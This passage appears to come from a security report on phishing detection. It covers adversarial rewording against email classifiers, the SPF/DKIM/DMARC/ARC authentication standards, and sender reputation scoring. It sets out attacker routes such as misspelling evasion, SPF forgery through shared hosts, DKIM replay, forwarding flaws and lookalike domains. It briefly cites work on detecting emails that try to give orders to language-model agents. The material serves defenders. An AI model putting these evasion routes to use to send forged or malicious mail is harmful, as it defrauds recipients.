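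A bigger problem is that the attacker in this experiment doesn't expect the repair. DeepWordBug searched for edits that would defeat a classifier with no spelling correction, and the researchers applied the correction afterwards. An attacker testing messages against the deployed filter would keep only the misspellings that it failed to correct. For example, "Please conform your bank details" is perfectly readable, but a spelling corrector has no reason to change "conform", which is a real word. Kulal and colleagues didn't test such an attack, so the 94% is best read as an upper limit on what the repair would achieve against someone who knew about it.

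The emails were also short, averaging about 43 words, apparently after common words were removed. DeepWordBug changed nine or ten of those words, a large part of the evidence available to the classifier. The same 30 edits would affect a smaller share of a long email.

Repair can also make classifiers perform worse on ordinary mail. In Kulal and colleagues' deployment results, it lowered F1 in 6 of the 15 combinations of classifier and text representation, although they conclude that it consistently improved their classifiers. The best combination overall, a small neural network using Word2Vec, was among the six, and its F1 fell from 86.64% to 84.39%. It caught more phishing (93.1% instead of 90.1%), but the reported precision implies that its false positive rate rose from about 3.6% to 5.5%. This may be because the corrector changes names and technical terms in legitimate mail into more common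 words.

Even the lower of those two rates would be too high for an inbox. The same neural network, with both stages of cleaning, had an F1 of 99.49% on test emails from the training period, so most of the decline came from testing on later mail. The experiment may even understate the problem. All the legitimate mail dates from 1997 to 2002 and all the phishing from 2005 or later, so a classifier could do well partly by detecting how old an email is.

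Spelling repair helps little against fluent text, which has few errors to correct. Kulal and colleagues tested their classifiers on 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama, chosen by hand from about 300. With Word2Vec, the second stage lowered detection for four of the five classifiers and raised it for the fifth, from 97.7% to 100%. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the emails were not written to evade a filter and the test included no legitimate mail to misclassify.

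Lowd and Meek's more accurate filter was also easier to attack with queries, and *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) raises the possibility that the same may be true of detectors of phishing by text message. Kulal and colleagues' results seem to fit this pattern. Without spelling repair, DeepWordBug reduced the neural network's recall from 92.4% to 28.5%, but reduced a nearest-neighbour classifier's recall only from 83.5% to 65.7%.

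The nearest-neighbour classifier may not be more robust, however. It labels an email by comparing it with the three most similar training emails, and if all three are phishing, changing one word often leaves the score unchanged. DeepWordBug chooses its edits based on how much they lower the score, so it has little information to guide it. A different kind of search might have been much more effective.

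### Training on reworded messages

Adversarial training adds reworded attacks, correctly labelled as malicious, to the training data. In its ideal form, the developer chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimise

Σ max loss(θ, x′, y)

where y is the correct label of a message x, and the maximum is over every permitted rewording x′ of that message. The developer is preparing for the worst version of each message. Nobody can list every way of rewording an email, so in practice a program or language model produces a sample. How much protection the classifier gains depends on how well the sample matches what attackers later send.

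In the Northfield example, the training set would gain polite notices about payroll records that lead to the same fake page. The classifier would learn to treat "payroll records" and "at your convenience" as mildly suspicious. This would help it catch the attacker's next polite notice, but it would also raise the scores of genuine notices from Northfield's payroll department.

Adversarial training helps against the attacks it prepares for. It helped the conventional classifiers that Afane and colleagues retrained on GPT-4o's rewrites. Kulal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gholampour and Verma in which adversarial training raised the F1 of a transformer-based phishing classifier from 86.2% to 91.7%.

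*PEEK* (2024) turned the method into a loop. A language model generated phishing emails, the system scored them for realism and use of persuasion, and the best ones went back into the training data for the next round. The researchers then trained detectors on the result and compared them with detectors trained on two other sets of phishing emails. The loop addressed a shortage of data, because privacy concerns keep most recent phishing mail out of public collections. But the models of 2024 are now old, and a detector trained on their output has learned how those models wrote. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of research on machine-written phishing, that success against one generator doesn't establish robustness against others.

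Ordinary test procedures can hide this weakness. Suppose a researcher makes ten rewrites of the Northfield email and randomly assigns eight to training and two to testing. The classifier can recognise the two test emails by the story they share with the training emails. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes the same problem in detecting emails that try to give orders to a language model. Random splits leave the same scenario templates in both the training and test sets, so a detector can do well by learning surface regularities. The paper uses a dataset collected in two phases, which lets researchers set a detector's threshold on one phase and test it on the next.

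Detectors can be much less accurate on unfamiliar mail. Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGEN*, used language models to generate a new collection of phishing and legitimate emails, then tested detectors trained on older public datasets. Accuracy was as much as 40 percentage points lower on the generated mail. The same kinds of detector had been nearly perfect when trained and tested on a single older dataset, so those scores were a poor guide to their accuracy on mail from other sources.

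In *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026) use six public email collections to examine one likely reason for such failures. A detector may learn quirks of a collection instead of signs of phishing. For example, if all the legitimate training mail comes from one company, the detector may treat the names of that company's staff and products as signs that a message is legitimate.

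*AURA* (2026) reports a much smaller loss for its own detection system. The system's F1 score was 0.986 on mail resembling its training data and 0.950 on an unfamiliar set that included real phishing from 2015 to 2025. The yearly score was highest in 2017, at 0.979, and lowest in 2025, at 0.925. The paper attributes the decline to more legitimate-looking domains and greater use of language models in writing the messages.

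That trend is fairly reassuring, but the legitimate emails in the test came from Enron, so the yearly scores measure how well the system separates new phishing from very old office mail, not how often it would block a legitimate email written in 2025. The system would probably have the most trouble with these recent emails if phishers and legitimate senders now use the same writing tools.

Retraining can recover some of the accuracy a classifier loses to rewording, but only after attackers have changed their emails. *PiMRef* (2025) argues that attackers can make these changes with less effort than defenders need to update a detector, because a detector learns only from the features of past attacks. Language models probably widen this gap, since an attacker can request a new style in one sentence, while the defender has to collect examples of it, label them, retrain, and check that legitimate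 mail still gets through.

### Making extra words harmless

A monotonic classifier offers something that adversarial training can't, a guarantee. If message B contains everything in message A and possibly more, then

score(B) ≥ score(A)

A word-weight filter satisfies this condition if its designer bans negative weights. Northfield's filter gave the fake payroll email a score of 4.3, and fifteen innocent words at −0.3 each brought it down to −0.2. With a minimum weight of zero, the score would stay at 4.3 however many innocent words the attacker added. Knowing the filter's weights or sending it thousands of test messages wouldn't help the attacker find a word that lowers the score, because there would be none.

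The guarantee makes it harder for genuine mail to get through. A long, genuine email from a colleague might mention "confirm" and "bank", which would raise its score from the starting −0.4 to 2.3. In the original filter, ten ordinary words at −0.3 each would reduce this to −0.7 and the email would arrive. The monotonic filter ignores the ordinary words and blocks the email. Northfield could raise its threshold to 2.5 to let such emails through, but the attacker could then get the fake payroll email through by deleting "urgent", which would bring its score to 2.3 as well.

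Incer and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in performance for malicious software, in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. Using more than a million programs, they built a monotonic classifier that detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% compared with a classifier free to use any feature in either direction.

Monotonic classifiers suit malware better than email. A malicious program needs certain functions to work, so an attacker can add harmless code much more easily than remove harmful code. In an email, replacing a word is almost as easy as adding one. Synonyms, misspellings and full rewrites all remove suspicious words, and the monotonic guarantee covers only additions.

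Every stage of the design also has to be monotonic. Word2Vec averages like those Kulal and colleagues used are not, because each added word reduces the weight of the others. A classifier that reads only the first 500 tokens has a similar problem, because padding at the start can push the request past the limit. Within these constraints, a monotonic filter fully defeats the word lists of 2004 and 2005, and it is the only one of the three repairs that an attacker can't defeat through repeated attempts.

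### When honest senders also use language models

The repairs so far depend on malicious text differing from honest text in a way a classifier could learn. Schuster and colleagues (2020) questioned this assumption in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. Stylometry identifies a text's author or type from its style. It can detect human deception because people tend to write differently when they lie. A language model writes in much the same style whatever the text's purpose, so style may show that a machine wrote the text but not whether it is honest.

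Schuster and colleagues tested classifiers on news text produced with language models, which were used for tasks such as completing and editing articles. The classifiers could identify machine text but had difficulty telling legitimate uses from deceptive ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of phishing and 5% of legitimate mail has the polished style of a language model. In a naive Bayes filter, that style adds log (80/5), or about 2.8, to a message's score, more than the word "urgent" did at Northfield. If honest senders adopt the same tools and the legitimate share rises to 60%, the style adds only log (80/60), or about 0.3. The filter may still recognise machine-written text perfectly, but doing so now barely helps it identify phishing, even though the phishing hasn't changed.

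Detectors of machine-written text are far from perfect. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested them on ten subject areas, leaving each one out of training in turn. Performance varied widely between areas, and adding more training data from other sources didn't solve the problem. According to the paper, the share of machine text caught at a false positive rate of 1% is more revealing than the usual overall score. A mail filter would need an even lower false positive rate, because each false positive would be an honest email that someone wrote without help.

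The argument applies only to style, and machine-written phishing can still contain false claims or odd requests. Style can still help show that a message doesn't sound like its supposed author, if the filter has that person's earlier mail for comparison. But a classifier that sorts strangers' messages by tone relies on a difference that disappears as honest people adopt the same software.

### Looking for the request

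A phishing message still has to ask for something, whatever its vocabulary, tone and story, so a classifier could look for the request and ignore the style. *SoK* recommends modelling intent because rewriting changes the surface cues but keeps the requested action.

In the emails that Park and colleagues collected, attackers used many different themes but mostly wanted the recipient to visit a phishing site. A classifier that recognised such requests would therefore need updating much less often than one that learned only the themes.

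A classifier designed to resist rewording might first check a message for a fixed list of signs, such as a claim to represent an employer, a request for account details, or a deadline, and then apply a rule to the combination it finds. Swapping synonyms wouldn't help the attacker much, because wording obscure enough to hide the request from a competent language model would probably confuse the recipient too.

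However, honest senders make the same requests. Payroll departments ask staff to confirm bank details, and banks ask customers to log in. Suppose a classifier recognises these requests without error in the hypothetical inbox of 100 malicious and 9,900 legitimate messages. If all the malicious messages and 10% of the legitimate ones contain such a request, the classifier flags 100 malicious and 990 legitimate messages, so its recall is 100% but its precision is about 9%.

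A filter could narrow the list to riskier requests, such as a change of bank account or a demand for a password. This would reduce false alarms, but attackers would learn which requests to avoid. They already have alternatives. Help Net Security reports that Cofense classed 18% of the malicious emails it identified in 2025 as conversational attacks, which ask for a reply or a routine business action. Cofense sells email security, but its figure covers corporate inboxes, where this kind of fraud is most profitable. An opening message such as "Are you free this afternoon?" contains a request, but a filter that blocked it would also block many ordinary messages between colleagues.

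The request may also be in an attached image, PDF or calendar invitation, a case that Park and colleagues say earlier research overlooked. A filter can extract text from these files, so this gap is easier to close than the others.

Detecting requests is still useful because it picks out the messages that deserve a closer look. In the hypothetical inbox, it would clear 8,910 of the legitimate emails and leave 1,090 messages to examine. Among those, Northfield's real payroll notice and the attacker's copy could be identical except for the link.

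## What do email authentication checks prove, and how do attackers pass them?

Northfield's real payroll notice and the attacker's copy can have the same wording, but three sender authentication standards make it hard for the attacker to send the copy from Northfield's own domain. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send for a domain, DKIM is a domain's digital signature on a message, and DMARC is a policy that ties both to the From address the reader sees.

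The word weights in a content classifier are secret, but anyone can look up a domain's SPF list, DKIM public key and DMARC policy. Attackers can use these records to find weakly protected domains. However, knowing a bank's public key doesn't help anyone forge its signature, and rewording a message doesn't change which server sent it.

### One message through the three checks

Suppose Northfield's bank owns bank.example and sends a genuine notice from alerts@bank.example. Northfield's mail server checks the notice against records in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory where domain owners publish technical information.

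For SPF, the server takes the domain from the envelope sender. It then fetches that domain's SPF record, in a format that Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, describe in detail. The bank's record might be:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/28 -all`

This record permits 16 numerical addresses and marks all others as failures. The server checks whether the machine that delivered the message has one of those addresses. If the record ended in `~all`, an unlisted machine would get only a "softfail", a weaker sign that it had no permission. If the ending were missing, the result would be "neutral", which gives the bank almost no protection.

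Under DKIM, the bank's server calculates a short fingerprint of the body and selected header fields, including From, before sending the notice. It signs the fingerprint with a private key and adds the signature and the signing domain's name to the header. Northfield's server fetches the matching public key from DNS and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the message and that the signed parts haven't changed since.

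On their own, these checks don't protect the From address. The envelope sender can belong to one domain, the signature to another and the From address to a third. For DMARC, Northfield's server therefore takes the domain in the From address and looks for a policy at _dmarc.bank.example. The current standard, by Herr and Levine (2026), *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, has this rule:

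DMARC pass = a policy record exists AND (aligned SPF pass OR aligned DKIM pass)

A domain that passed SPF or DKIM is "aligned" if it matches the domain in the From address. The two must be identical in strict mode, but in relaxed mode, the default, they only need to share an organisational domain, which is usually the name the organisation registered. A signature from mail.bank.example therefore aligns with a From address at news.bank.example in relaxed mode. The server finds the organisational domain by looking for policy records at successively shorter names, using at most eight queries. Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

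A message passes DMARC if either SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that aligns with the one in the From address. Legitimate mail can therefore still pass when a technical fault breaks one check, but an attacker has to get past only the weaker of the two.

### Two fraudulent messages

Suppose an attacker sends Northfield two fraudulent emails. The first claims to come from bank.example, but the attacker sends it through an account at a bulk-mail company, bulk.example. The second comes from bank-secure.example, a lookalike domain that the attacker has registered.

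| | Sent through bulk.example | Sent from the lookalike domain |
|---|---|---|
| From address | alerts@bank.example | alerts@bank-secure.example |
| Envelope sender | bounce@bulk.example | bounce@bank-secure.example |
| SPF | Pass for bulk.example | Pass for bank-secure.example |
| DKIM | Pass for bulk.example | Pass for bank-secure.example |
| Alignment with From | None | Both |
| DMARC | Fail | Pass |

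The email sent through bulk.example correctly passes SPF and DKIM, because that company's server did send and sign it. A filter that only counted passes would rate the email favorably, but DMARC fails because neither pass is for the bank's domain.

A legitimate newsletter can produce the same results if the bank hired bulk.example to send its mail but forgot to arrange a signature in the bank's own name. DMARC can't distinguish this mistake from fraud. The bank can correct it by publishing a key for bulk.example to use when signing on the bank's behalf.

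The lookalike email passes all three checks, which worked as designed, because the attacker owns bank-secure.example and has published a server list, a key and a policy for it. Anyone can register bank-secure.example, with a hyphen, but only the bank can create secure.bank.example, with a dot. Herr and Levine place lookalike domains and false display names outside the scope of DMARC, so an attacker can also write "Your Bank" in front of any address.

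### What a pass proves

A DMARC pass proves that the message came from a server on the SPF list of a domain that aligns with the From address, that it carries a valid signature from such a domain, or both.

When a message passes, receivers usually infer that the domain's owner authorised it, which is also how Herr and Levine define a pass. But Herr and Levine warn that if the owner's settings are too permissive, a message can pass even though the owner didn't intend it to. The inference is sound only if the owner keeps the server list restrictive and the private key secret.

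The checks validate the domain but not the part of the address before the @ sign, so a pass doesn't identify the person who wrote the message. If Northfield's own server lets an intern send mail as payroll@northfield.example, the message will pass. A pass also doesn't mean that the domain's owner is honest, or that the message is safe or wanted.

Email authentication mainly helps a filter credit or blame the right domain for a message, which is the basis of sender reputation. A failed check proves less than a pass, since authorised messages can fail too.

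### What the receiver does after a failure

In the DMARC record, the domain owner chooses one of three policies for messages that fail. With "none", the owner expresses no preference. With "quarantine", the owner asks receivers to treat the messages as suspicious, and with "reject", to refuse them. The policy also covers subdomains unless the owner sets a different one for them, so an attacker can't avoid it by inventing a subdomain such as accounts.bank.example.

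The receiver makes the final decision. Herr and Levine forbid receivers to reject a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject". Without other evidence, receivers should quarantine it. (One passage of the standard uses the weaker "should not" instead of "must not".) Herr and Levine admit that few receivers do anything to protect forwarded mail and that their advice probably won't change this. A message forged in the name of a bank with a strict policy will therefore probably be refused or put in the spam folder, depending on the recipient's mail provider.

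If a DNS lookup fails during a DMARC check, the message neither passes nor fails. The receiver can deliver it anyway or ask the sending server to try again later.

A refusal can also help the attacker. The phishing kit TheMailer can't determine whether a test message landed in the spam folder because of its words or its sender, but a refusal that mentions DMARC shows that the sender was the problem. Herr and Levine recognise this risk but point out that an honest sender needs the same information to fix a faulty setup.

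Moving a domain to a strict policy is slow. Herr and Levine want owners who are considering "reject" to start with "none" for at least a month, then use "quarantine" for at least as long. Meanwhile, the owner studies receivers' reports of which servers send mail in the domain's name. These often reveal a forgotten server or an outside company that sends the owner's invoices. While the policy is "none", receivers must not treat mail differently because of it, even when a forgery of the domain fails DMARC.

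### Why forwarding and mailing lists break the checks

Suppose a Northfield employee gave the bank an old university address that forwards everything to work. When the university's server forwards a notice from the bank, Northfield's server sees the university's numerical address, which isn't on the bank's list, so SPF normally fails. If the university hasn't altered the message, the bank's DKIM signature is still valid and DMARC passes. For this reason, Herr and Levine require domains with a "reject" policy to sign their mail and not rely on SPF alone.

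Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often alter messages. A list may add its name to the subject line or a footer to the body, and either change can invalidate the author's signature. The list's server may pass SPF for the list's own domain, but that domain doesn't align with the author's address, so a legitimate message with an invalidated signature fails DMARC.

If Northfield refuses mail from the list, the list's software may also mark the employee's address as invalid and cancel the subscription. Herr and Levine therefore advise against publishing a "reject" policy for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. Large consumer mail providers nevertheless began publishing such policies more than ten years ago.

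Mailing lists adapted to DMARC by replacing the author's From address with one at the list's own domain. The message then passes DMARC, but the pass no longer confirms anything about the author's domain. This practice may also get readers used to seeing a familiar name beside an unfamiliar address, as in many phishing emails.

### What ARC tried to repair

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was meant to preserve the original results. Each participating server records which checks the message passed on arrival and signs that record. Northfield's server could then read a signed record that the bank's signature was valid when the message reached the mailing list, before the list added its footer.

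But Northfield would have to trust the mailing list's server. A dishonest server could record a pass for a forged message and sign the record with a valid signature. Adams and Levine (2026) conclude in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* that receivers needed a reputation system covering potentially thousands of intermediaries, and that nobody managed to build one for the whole Internet. Early users mostly kept lists of intermediaries they already trusted. ARC worked best within a single organisation, where the receiver also controlled the other servers.

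ARC also did not record what the intermediary had changed. Northfield's server could determine that a mailing list had handled the message, but not whether the list had added a footer or replaced the link.

### The state of the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the main technical standards for email, published the revised DMARC standard as RFC 9989 on 19 May 2026. According to Herr and Levine's IETF page, it is a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of an Internet standard. It replaces a 2015 specification that was informational, not a formal standard.

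The IETF is moving to retire ARC. ARC's developers announced it in October 2015, and the IETF published it as an experiment in July 2019 (*RFC 8617 “The Authenticated Received Chain” Published*, 2019). Adams and Levine recommend reclassifying it as "Historic" and advise against new deployments between separate organisations. The history page for the IETF's *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (2026) shows that the DMARC working group took up the proposal on 22 April 2026. A blog post by CaptainDNS, which is not an IETF source, says the target for completing the change is about November 2026.

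DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, is still a draft. The version in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) is dated 1 November 2026. Under DKIM2, each server that forwards a message adds a signature covering the envelope addresses used at that stage. A server that changes the message also records how to undo the change. Northfield's server could therefore remove the mailing list's footer and check the bank's signature against the original text.

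This would repair much of the damage that mailing lists do to legitimate mail, and a receiver could see who had changed a link. The receiver would still have to decide whether to trust the server that made the change, and Clayton and colleagues expect receivers to base that decision on reputation. DKIM2 also wouldn't stop the owner of bank-secure.example, who can sign with it as easily as with the old standard.

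### How attackers get past the checks

Some attackers get a false pass for a domain they don't control, while others send from a domain or account whose mail correctly passes.

| Route | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak configuration | The real domain's records permit the attacker's server, or there is no policy to fail |
| Disagreement between programs | The reader sees a different sender from the one that the server checked |
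| Forwarding flaws | A trusted server passes on a forgery from an approved address |
| Replay | A valid signature reaches recipients for whom the signer never intended the message |
| Lookalike domain | The reader mistakes the attacker's domain for a trusted one |
| Compromised account | A genuine server accepts the attacker's login |
| Abused service | A legitimate company sends the attacker's text |

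### Weak configuration

Czybik and colleagues studied how domain owners configure SPF by examining the records of 12.8 million domains, taken from lists of popular websites from January to May 2023. Of these domains, 56.5% had an SPF record and 13.6% had a DMARC record. Among the million most popular, the shares were 60.2% and 22.6%. More than three-quarters of the most popular domains therefore had no DMARC policy of their own, and forging a From address at one of them would usually not cause a DMARC failure. These figures are probably too low for 2026, because they predate large mail providers' rules requiring bulk senders to authenticate their email.

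Many SPF records were very permissive. Czybik and colleagues report that 34.7% of domains with an SPF record authorised more than 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail. About a third authorised fewer than 20.

The long lists mostly come from an SPF instruction called "include", which adds another organisation's list to the domain's own. A company that buys email from Microsoft typically includes Microsoft's list. About 2.46 million domains in the study did so, each authorising 491,520 addresses. Google's list had 328,960. One web-hosting list had more than a million and appeared in the records of about 415,000 domains. The French hosting company OVH needed only two.

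Sharing a list with thousands of other customers is dangerous only if one customer can send mail in another's name. To test whether this was possible, the researchers rented web space from five hosting companies for about €30 in total, then sent themselves emails in the names of other domains whose SPF records authorised the same hosts.

| Host | Addresses on its list | Domains open to forgery |
|---|---|---|
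| 1 | 177,168 | 24,959 |
| 2 | 514 | 713 |
| 3 | 2,052 | 264 |
| 4 | 3,074 | 159 |
| 5 | 672 | 0 |

The forged emails passed SPF at four of the five hosts. Together, those four hosts exposed 26,095 domains, including some belonging to banks, health insurers and political parties. One host accounted for 96% of the domains.

The host with 672 addresses blocked every attempt, while the one with 514 exposed 713 domains. So the number of addresses seems to matter less than whether the host stops customers from using one another's domains. Five hosts are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The researchers also chose hosts with short contracts and no residency requirement, but an attacker would probably look for the same things.

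The experiment tested SPF, not DMARC. But if the forged From address and the envelope sender use the same domain, the SPF pass is aligned, and DMARC passes too. Even a "reject" policy wouldn't help, because it applies only to messages that fail. A domain owner who has to keep a permissive host on the list can mark its entry as neutral, as Herr and Levine suggest. Mail from that host then needs a valid DKIM signature to pass DMARC. The group that revised DMARC considered dropping SPF from it but couldn't agree.

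Outright mistakes were less common; Czybik and colleagues found them in 2.9% of SPF records. Many of these records exceeded the limit of ten DNS lookups, often because the owner had copied faulty instructions from a hosting company. One company's recommended record needed 14 lookups and accounted for more than 68,000 of the affected domains. In 36,743 cases, the record referred to a domain name that didn't exist. This mistake is potentially more serious because an attacker can register the name, if it is available, and in effect write part of the victim's list of approved servers.

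The researchers sent 111,951 emails to the operators of domains with errors. Two weeks later, the total number of errors had fallen by 3.3%. They count this as the campaign's success rate, which is probably too generous. Missing-record errors fell by 2.9% in the same period, even though the researchers had not written to operators about them, while other errors fell by 3.6%. The two groups may not be strictly comparable, but much of the improvement might have happened without the emails.

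### When two programs read the same message differently

The mail server usually checks a message, and a separate program displays it. If the two interpret an unusual header differently, the server can authenticate one address while the reader sees another, even if neither program is obviously broken.

Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*, systematically looked for such inconsistencies. According to Czybik and colleagues, Shen's team built attacks on several authentication standards from details that mail programs implement differently, then proposed more precise wording for the standards. Czybik and colleagues also describe research by Deccio and others in which several mail servers ignored errors and ambiguities in SPF records. Some servers may therefore accept a message that others would fail.

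The DMARC standard still leaves some of these decisions to the receiver. It assumes that a message has a single, properly formed From field. If the field names several domains, the receiver may stop the check or continue, and Herr and Levine treat malformed messages as outside the scope of the standard. A receiver can remove much of the danger by refusing such messages before any other program reads them. This might block some legitimate mail from badly written software, but every legitimate sender can be expected to provide a valid From field, even though a bank can't be expected to word its messages in a particular way.

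### Forwarding flaws and replay

Forwarding can break authentication for honest mail, but it can also let forged mail pass. Suppose a mail company uses the same servers to forward messages for some customers and send ordinary mail for others. A customer that sends mail through the company, such as the bank, has to include those servers in its SPF record. If the company forwards a message with a forged envelope sender at bank.example and leaves that address unchanged, the message arrives from a server that the bank has approved, so SPF passes even though the bank didn't send it.

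In *Forward Pass*, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how different kinds of forwarding change message headers. According to Czybik and colleagues, some kinds allowed the researchers to send spoofed emails undetected. Mail companies can prevent the attack described above by checking messages before forwarding them or by using separate servers for forwarded mail, but the bank can't make either change itself.

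ARC created a similar risk. A receiver that accepted ARC records from a careless or compromised intermediary could deliver a message that would otherwise have failed. Adams and Levine warn that attackers could route mail through such intermediaries.

In a replay attack, an attacker obtains one malicious message with a valid DKIM signature from a reputable domain, perhaps by opening an account there, and then sends many copies of it from other servers. The copies still pass DKIM because the signature covers the message but not the envelope address used to deliver it. They may fail SPF, but DMARC requires only one aligned pass.

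An attacker who replays a signed message can't change any signed part of it without invalidating the signature, so the copies have to be nearly identical. The attacker therefore can't send each recipient a different version, which language models otherwise make easy. A filter that recognises repeated messages has a good chance of catching replayed mail once it has identified the first copies.

DKIM2 would make replay easier to detect by including the envelope recipient in the signature. If the original signature names the attacker's mailbox and a copy arrives at Northfield with no record of how it got there, Northfield's server can treat it as suspicious.

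### Lookalike domains, stolen accounts and borrowed services

An attacker can avoid these technical difficulties by registering a lookalike domain. It costs a few dollars, and publishing SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it costs nothing extra. But the domain is new and its name is slightly wrong, so the filter or the reader might notice.

A compromised account has neither of these weaknesses. If an attacker steals a Northfield payroll employee's password, the company's own server will send and sign the fraudulent email. The address will be genuine, and the attacker may be able to reply within an existing conversation. No DNS record can prevent this, because the records identify the company's server, which did send the message. Northfield has to prevent the theft of the account or notice when someone starts using it differently.

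Attackers can also use services that send email for their customers, such as file-sharing, survey or invoicing companies. For example, an attacker might open a file-sharing account, name a document "Payroll details to confirm" and share it with a Northfield employee. The service sends its usual notification, which passes authentication for the service's domain. Northfield can't block that domain without losing genuine notifications. The service's template limits what the attacker can write, but a document name and a link may be enough.

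Stolen accounts and abused services are harder to replace than lookalike domains. An attacker can lose a stolen account if its owner changes the password, and a service can close an abusive customer's account. But while the access lasts, the attacker's messages pass the authentication checks and come from a domain that many recipients already know.

### How much malicious mail passes

AegisAI's figure of 72.6% is the authentication pass rate only for AI-written attacks that reached the inbox, not for all malicious email. A filter that favours authenticated mail will make the pass rate higher in the inbox than among all attacks.

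Suppose attackers send 1,000 emails, of which 300 pass DMARC and 700 fail, and the filter delivers 120 of those that pass and 45 of those that fail. About 73% of the 165 delivered emails passed DMARC, compared with 30% of all 1,000. AegisAI's figure is therefore compatible with a much lower overall pass rate.

Pass rates also depend on which check the researcher counts. The fraudulent email sent through bulk.example passes SPF and DKIM but fails DMARC. A study that counted any pass would count this email as passing, while a study of DMARC would not.

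Interisle found that criminals had registered 77% of phishing domains themselves. Anyone who owns a domain can make its mail pass authentication checks, so the criminals could have sent email that passed from most of these domains. But a phishing domain may only host the fake website while the email comes from somewhere else, so the 77% doesn't measure how many phishing messages passed.

The overall rate determines how much weight a filter should give to the result. Suppose 95% of legitimate mail passes DMARC. In a naive Bayes filter like Northfield's, the weights for two possible pass rates among malicious mail would be:

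| Malicious mail that passes | Weight of a pass | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | log (30/95) = −1.2 | log (70/5) = 2.6 |
| 73% | log (73/95) = −0.3 | log (27/5) = 1.7 |

A DMARC failure is a useful warning at either rate, but a pass becomes almost uninformative as more attackers authenticate their mail. The fake payroll email padded with innocent words scored −0.2, just low enough for delivery. A DMARC failure would have raised its score to at least 1.5 and blocked it. But the attacker sent it from northfield-payroll.example, which passes DMARC, so counting the result would lower the email's score slightly.

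## What does a sender's record add to a verified address?

A DMARC pass identifies the domain responsible for a message to Northfield's server, but doesn't show whether that domain has behaved well. Sender reputation, a score based on the past behaviour of a domain, server or account, provides that information. It depends on authentication, because if a provider kept records for unverified names, any forger could exploit the bank's good record or ruin it.

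### From past mail to a score

Suppose Northfield's mail provider estimates the share of a domain's mail that is malicious as

r = (m + kp) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of messages the domain has sent in the past 90 days, and m is the number of those that turned out to be malicious. The provider's guess for an unknown domain is p, and k is the number of messages that guess counts as. A new domain's r equals p, and the record gradually replaces the guess as the domain sends more messages.

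Northfield's filter has so far started every message at −0.4, the log odds for mail in general. With reputation, it can start from the sender's own log odds, log [r / (1 − r)]. The table sets p at 60% and k at 20. The words in the original fake payroll email add 4.7 to the score, and the words in the version with fifteen innocent words add 0.2.

| Sending domain | Messages | Malicious | r | Start | Original email | Padded email |
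|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0.4 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| The same, after harmless mail | 100 | 0 | 10% | −2.2 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Known for spam | 50 | 40 | 74% | 1.1 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Established company | 10,000 | 5 | 0.2% | −6.4 | −1.7 | −6.2 |

The filter used to deliver the padded email, but now blocks it when it comes from a new domain. The attacker can get it delivered again by sending 100 harmless messages first, which is presumably why the phishing kit TheMailer automatically exchanges mail between the attacker's own accounts. If the attacker steals an account at the established company, the filter delivers even the original email with all three suspicious words. Reputation therefore makes new domains less useful to attackers and stolen accounts more useful.

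The length of the record also matters. If the established company's domain suddenly sent 100 malicious messages, its r would rise only to about 1.2%, because 10,000 older messages would dilute them. Counting messages over a shorter period would make the score react faster but also let spammers recover sooner. West, Aviv and Chang, in *Mitigating Spam Using Spatio-Temporal Reputation*, found that 25% of the numerical addresses removed from a blocklist were back on it within ten days, so a provider that erased an address's record when the address left the list would lose useful evidence.

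### Judging a server by its behaviour

Older reputation systems kept records for IP addresses, the numerical addresses of sending machines, but these records are often missing or out of date. *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2009) reports that about 10% of the addresses sending spam on a given day had not appeared before. It presents a classifier, SNARE, that can score an address with little or no history of its own.

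SNARE uses 13 features, none of which requires reading the message, although one is its length. The most informative was the sending machine's network, such as a particular internet provider's. Twenty networks contained 42% of the addresses that sent spam. Other features included the density of mail senders at neighbouring addresses and the distance between sender and recipient. About 90% of legitimate messages travelled 2,500 miles or less, compared with 28% of spam.

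The classifier combines these features in a weighted sum:

F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₘfₘ(x)

Each fₘ is either a feature or a simple rule taken from a decision tree. A made-up example of such a rule is "the machine accepts no incoming connections and the recipient is more than 5,000 miles away". Training sets the weights aₘ and penalises large ones.

Hao and colleagues tested SNARE on logs from the security company McAfee, covering 14 days in 2007. The server they studied handled about 25 million messages a day from 1.3 million addresses. They used the first week to choose the features and sampled about a million messages a day for the tests. They set recall at 70%, roughly what blocklists achieved, and measured how much legitimate mail SNARE misclassified:

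| Evidence | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| The sender's network alone | 0.76% |
| The first packet of data from the sender | 0.44% |
| One whole message | 0.29% |
| The above plus 24 hours of history | 0.20% |
| The same, for addresses absent from the training data | 5.2% |

A server could refuse a suspicious connection after the first packet, before it receives any of the email. Adding a day of the sender's history to this check halves the false positive rate.

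The last row shows how a missing record harms honest senders. SNARE would block about 20 of Northfield's 9,900 legitimate messages if they all came from familiar addresses, and about 515 if they all came from unfamiliar ones. Because the training data covered only three days, a charity that writes once a month would usually count as unfamiliar, even if it isn't new.

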